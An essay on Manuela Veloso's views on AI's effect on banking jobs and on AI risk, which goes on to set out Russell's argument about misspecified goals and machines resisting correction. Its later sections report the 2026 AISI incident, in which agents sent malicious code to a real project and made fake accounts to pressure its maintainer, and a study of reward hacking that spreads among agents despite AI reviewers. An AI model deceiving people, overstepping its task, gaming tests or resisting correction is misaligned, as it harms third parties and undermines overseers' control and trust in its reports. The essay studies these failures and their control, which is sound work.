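When Veloso gave the lecture and the school talk, she was an executive at a bank that was investing heavily in AI, and such a bank would prefer the message that AI helps its staff rather than replaces them. But CMU Portugal's *Manuela Veloso* (2017) reports that she already believed, a year before she joined the bank, that AI did not threaten work as we know it.

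Figures from JPMorgan itself show how much depends on demand. According to Quartz (2026), one of the bank's executives credited AI systems that analyse overnight market data, research and clients' holdings with a 20 per cent rise in gross sales in private banking. He expected that each banker could eventually serve about 50 per cent more clients. If the bank finds that many more clients, it will need as many bankers as it has now. If it doesn't, it could serve its present clients with a third fewer. (The 20 per cent is the bank's own attribution, and sales can rise for other reasons.)

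Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, has described AI's effect on jobs in different ways. In December 2025 he said that AI "will eliminate jobs", according to Short (2026), in *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold*. In May 2026 he told Bloomberg that it would reduce the bank's jobs "down the road", as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Prioritizing AI Hires Over Bankers* reports. By July he was urging calm and arguing that JPMorgan retrains and redeploys its workers instead of cutting headcount, according to Revell (2026), in *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs*. These statements could all be true if the bank moves people to other work and does not replace those who leave. *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* (2026) reports that the bank issued this warning at the start of December 2026. Disruption could mean a changed job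 as well as a lost one, but the warning still differs greatly from Veloso's view in 2017.

The evidence is most worrying for beginners. Debasish Patnaik, a senior partner at McKinsey, told Short that banks are cutting their classes of junior analysts by as much as two thirds, even though they draw about 62 per cent of their AI talent from those classes. Some banks are still hiring. Bank of America was taking on 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 full-time recruits, though it wants its total headcount to stay flat. AI may not be the only cause of the cuts. Dimon suspects that many companies use it as cover for removing people they should never have hired. Mousavizadeh and Ayles found that the number of AI staff at banks grew at every level of experience, but at the three banks that rank highest for AI, senior AI staff were joining at twice the rate of juniors.

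Patnaik calls banking "an apprenticeship business", in which junior analysts later become managing directors. Short adds that the industry broadly accepts making slide decks and valuation models as a necessary way to learn, and Veloso's system was built to take over the slide decks. A bank that follows AI-first architecture could have a good reason for giving AI each easy task, but still find in ten years that too few of its people have learned to do the hard ones.

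## Veloso's optimism about AI risk and her warning about AI agents

Veloso's confidence about jobs is part of a wider confidence that people will use AI well. She explained it most fully in *Humanity and AI will be inseparable* (Brandom, 2016), an interview with The Verge. When the interviewer raised the fear that humanity would be doomed once AI outpaced human intelligence, Veloso replied, "I am a complete optimist." She argued that people invented the technology ("It didn't come from the sky from aliens"), so it is up to them to use it well. She trusted them to do so because they know it needs careful handling. She thought the best thing to do was to "leave the robots alone" and invest in education.

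By education Veloso meant more than technical training. She talked about people knowing and caring for each other, and about curing cancer and ending poverty. In her 2017 essay, she argued more narrowly that because people program AI systems, society should educate them to build beneficial ones. She also wrote that AI will arrive a little every day, with each new app and algorithm, rather than "in one shot". She doesn't explain why this is reassuring, but presumably it gives people time to notice and correct mistakes.

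Her optimism did not depend on machines remaining limited. She told Brandom that general AI, a system that can handle many kinds of task, was an extremely hard problem, but that researchers were on a good path towards it.

In December 2016 Veloso told the Portuguese online newspaper *Observador* that AI was "a wake-up call to Humanity". If people were afraid, she said in remarks that CMU Portugal quotes in English, they had to come together to rule out the possibility of AI dominating humanity. The will to prevent it had to come from people, because "technology itself does not 'want'". She repeated the call to humanity in a newspaper interview the following March, *Preferia uma decisão médica combinada entre robô e médico* (Margato, 2017). When Margato suggested that robots could surpass us, she answered that they might have knowledge but not life, feelings or a soul. This answer doesn't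 explain how people would stay in charge of machines.

Veloso described robots as "like a third species, along with pets and humans" in National Geographic's *The robot revolution has arrived* (2020). She was talking about getting used to robots in daily life, not about risk. But the comparison fits awkwardly with her remark that technology does not want anything, because a dog wants things and can bite somebody even if its owner means well.

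### The problem of the wrong goal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argues that well-meaning people can still build a machine that does harm. In Carroll's 2020 podcast interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he says that AI researchers have always built systems that take objectives from people and find ways to achieve them. But people cannot state their objectives completely.

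His example is a passenger who says, "Take me to the airport." If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, a human driver understands that the passenger did not mean "no matter what" and gives up. A machine that has only the stated objective might drive 200 miles round the bay and arrive an hour after the flight has left, or try to cross the water.

A more capable system is more dangerous because it finds more ways to reach its objective, including some that its makers never thought to forbid. It may also resist correction, because it won't achieve its current objective if people switch it off or redirect it. None of this requires malice, or wanting anything in the human sense. Russell points out that an eyelid closes when a finger comes near, just as it would if it had worked out the danger. Similarly, a machine can behave as if it wanted something. Educating its makers would help them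 think of more exceptions, but not every exception.

Russell's remedy is to have machines learn what people want by observing how they behave, instead of giving them fixed goals. A machine that is unsure of the goal has a reason to ask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless car could take a shortcut along a rough road. There is a 90 per cent chance that the passenger would like it, worth 10 points, and a 10 per cent chance that they would hate it, worth −50. If the car goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If asking subtracts one point and the car drops the idea when the passenger objects, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so it asks. A car that is certain the passenger wants the shortcut calculates 10 for going ahead and 9 for asking, so it never asks, even when it is wrong.

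Veloso's view is closer to this than her optimism suggests. She told Brandom that a navigation app could ask drivers whether they were in a hurry or would enjoy a scenic detour. So she too wanted machines to ask people what they want, as well as to ask for help with lift buttons. She and Russell disagree about what happens when a machine does not ask. Veloso relies on people to notice the mistake and correct it. Russell's side argues that a sufficiently capable system might stop people from correcting it, so its makers have to solve the problem before they build it.

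Russell, like Veloso, expects people to fix the problem, so they agree about who is responsible. If Veloso's "education" includes training researchers to solve it, her optimism becomes a prediction that they will do so in time. The fact that people made the technology is weak evidence for that prediction, since people also made leaded petrol while knowing that lead was poisonous.

### The AAAI panel

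Veloso had encountered these questions well before 2016. AAAI lists her among the 25 members of its 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures. According to *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the association's president convened the panel to reflect on the effects of machine intelligence on society and to consider whether guidelines for research, or policies to constrain autonomous systems, would be worthwhile.

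The organisers followed the model of a 1975 meeting where biologists discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. Selman, the panel's co-chair, recalls in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, a general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Five years later, he adds, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating.

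The panel's mood, as a co-chair summarized it, resembles what Veloso said in 2016, but the summary describes a group and cannot be treated as her own statement. Her 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute also does not mean that she signed the institute's open letter.

In the Verge interview, the 2017 essay, and her interviews with Margato and Evident, Veloso neither took a position on government regulation of AI nor estimated the risk of human extinction. Her closest remark on extinction is the one about AI dominating humanity. She called for people to act together but named no law or institution. She came closest to proposing a rule for companies when she told Margato that firms with fleets of cars should pay to retrain people who lose their jobs to driverless cars, though she added that she didn't know how this would be done.

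### "The wild west of AI agents"

In April 2026, two months after Veloso announced her departure from JPMorgan Chase, Evident asked her what breakthrough might change banking. She talked about AI agents and soon began to warn about them. Companies digitised their records in the 1990s and may now have serious trouble managing the data. She said they may have the same trouble with agents in a few years. She asked who would know whether the agents were "actually doing what they declare they do", how a firm would close down agents that nobody used or that kept producing wrong outputs, and how it could trust agents to follow its policies and values.

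Her remedy is "the AI control of AI agents", which she called the pending breakthrough. She wants agents that keep learning from people and from their own experience, and use what they learn to control other agents. She warned that without such agents, "it may be the wild west of AI agents".

Some of these problems are harder than others. A firm can find unused agents with little more than a register of each agent's owner and the date of its last task. Catching wrong outputs requires a way to determine the right ones. Deciding whether an agent follows the firm's values takes judgement. An AI controller would be most useful for that last task, but its mistakes would also be hardest to see there.

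The interview mostly extends her earlier view. She still describes a problem that people can solve by building better systems, and she expects the people who build them to get ahead. She is discussing how firms manage agents, and forgetting to switch one off is a far smaller danger than human extinction. But two parts of her earlier argument no longer hold. She no longer advises leaving the machines alone, since she wants people to study agents now. Gradual arrival is also no longer reassuring, because a firm can lose track of its agents by adding a few at a time.

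Six weeks later, Veloso gave her talk at the Lisbon Academy of Sciences. Her abstract does not mention the wild west or AI control, though she may have raised them in the talk. In it, she looks forward to agents that collaborate and continuously learn. The challenges she lists, reasoning and correctness, concern competence, but an agent that reasons well can still break the rules.

### A test that reached real people

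This happened in July 2026 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had asked agents to solve a security exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic, which developed Claude Mythos 5, reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that nine of those 10 were among that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) says in its October account that no real-world harm resulted.

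Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that it did so to complete the task, as one would expect from Russell's argument. The test conditions contributed. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules. But in other runs it misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed. AISI also warns that these were few events in unusual conditions, so they don't show how often such things would happen elsewhere.

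The incident is awkward for the argument from responsibility, because few people know more about the risks of AI than AISI's staff. They had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by their own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Because the improvement was gradual, they had time to change course but no obvious moment to do so. But Veloso could point to the maintainer, a careful person who read the code before accepting it. AISI also credits human judgement, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

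The follow-up research bears directly on her question about what agents declare. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers ran simulated versions of the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

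CoBots stopped and asked for help when they recognised a limit, but Mythos 5 went past limits that it could often recognise when asked about them. A controller therefore has to watch what agents do as well as question them. AISI's general security monitoring detected the misconduct only after the fact, so the institute is now introducing a modest version of what Veloso wants, monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test.

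### Agents that supervise agents

A controller would also have to deal with agents' influence on one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that every correct program failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault.

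Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, and an automatic check marked a program as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These agents all ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid also used to test several ways of stopping the spread:

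| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| The same warning, with a cheat not marked either way | 20% |

The reviewer is the closest thing in the study to Veloso's controller. It ran on the same model as the workers and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 workers cheated after seeing the cheat in the record. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that they learn a working method even from a rejected one. The reviewer could reject a program but could not remove it from the record or stop the agent that wrote it, so it had little control in Veloso's sense. No one has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats would stop the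 spread.

Even a very accurate reviewer may not be accurate enough for a large firm. Suppose that 1,000 agents share one record and 7 per cent of them, or 70, cheat without any prompting. If the reviewer wrongly approves one cheat in 172, the chance that it approves at least one of the 70 is 1 − (171/172)⁷⁰, or about a third. Other agents would then see an accepted cheat, the condition in which nearly all of them cheated. The estimate is rough because the error rate is based on a single error in 172. The warnings also worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards, so a controller needs to act before it approves the work, not in a later audit.

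Veloso also wants controllers to learn continuously from experience, but this may let bad habits persist. When Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. A firm could therefore replace its controllers often to clear out bad habits, but it would lose much of what they had learned. This is an extrapolation, because Vaid measured the habit in workers, not reviewers.

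Cheating does not spread to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A firm could therefore choose a more resistant model as its controller, but the maker's name is not a reliable guide. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, and Mythos 5 comes from the same company as Opus 5.5.

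All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted. There are signs of similar behaviour outside such experiments. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages with instructions that later agents found and used. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misconduct that seems to have spread through a message board, with no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop it. But the foundation points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have needed less persuading than Vaid's agents, most of which behaved honestly when alone.

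Veloso's proposal is attractive because it gives people less to watch. If one controller can look after 50 agents, a firm with 1,000 agents has 20 controllers for its staff to supervise. But those staff would then depend on the controllers' reports, and they would have to ask the same question about each controller that Veloso asks about the agents. To answer it, somebody would still have to check a sample of the agents' work directly.
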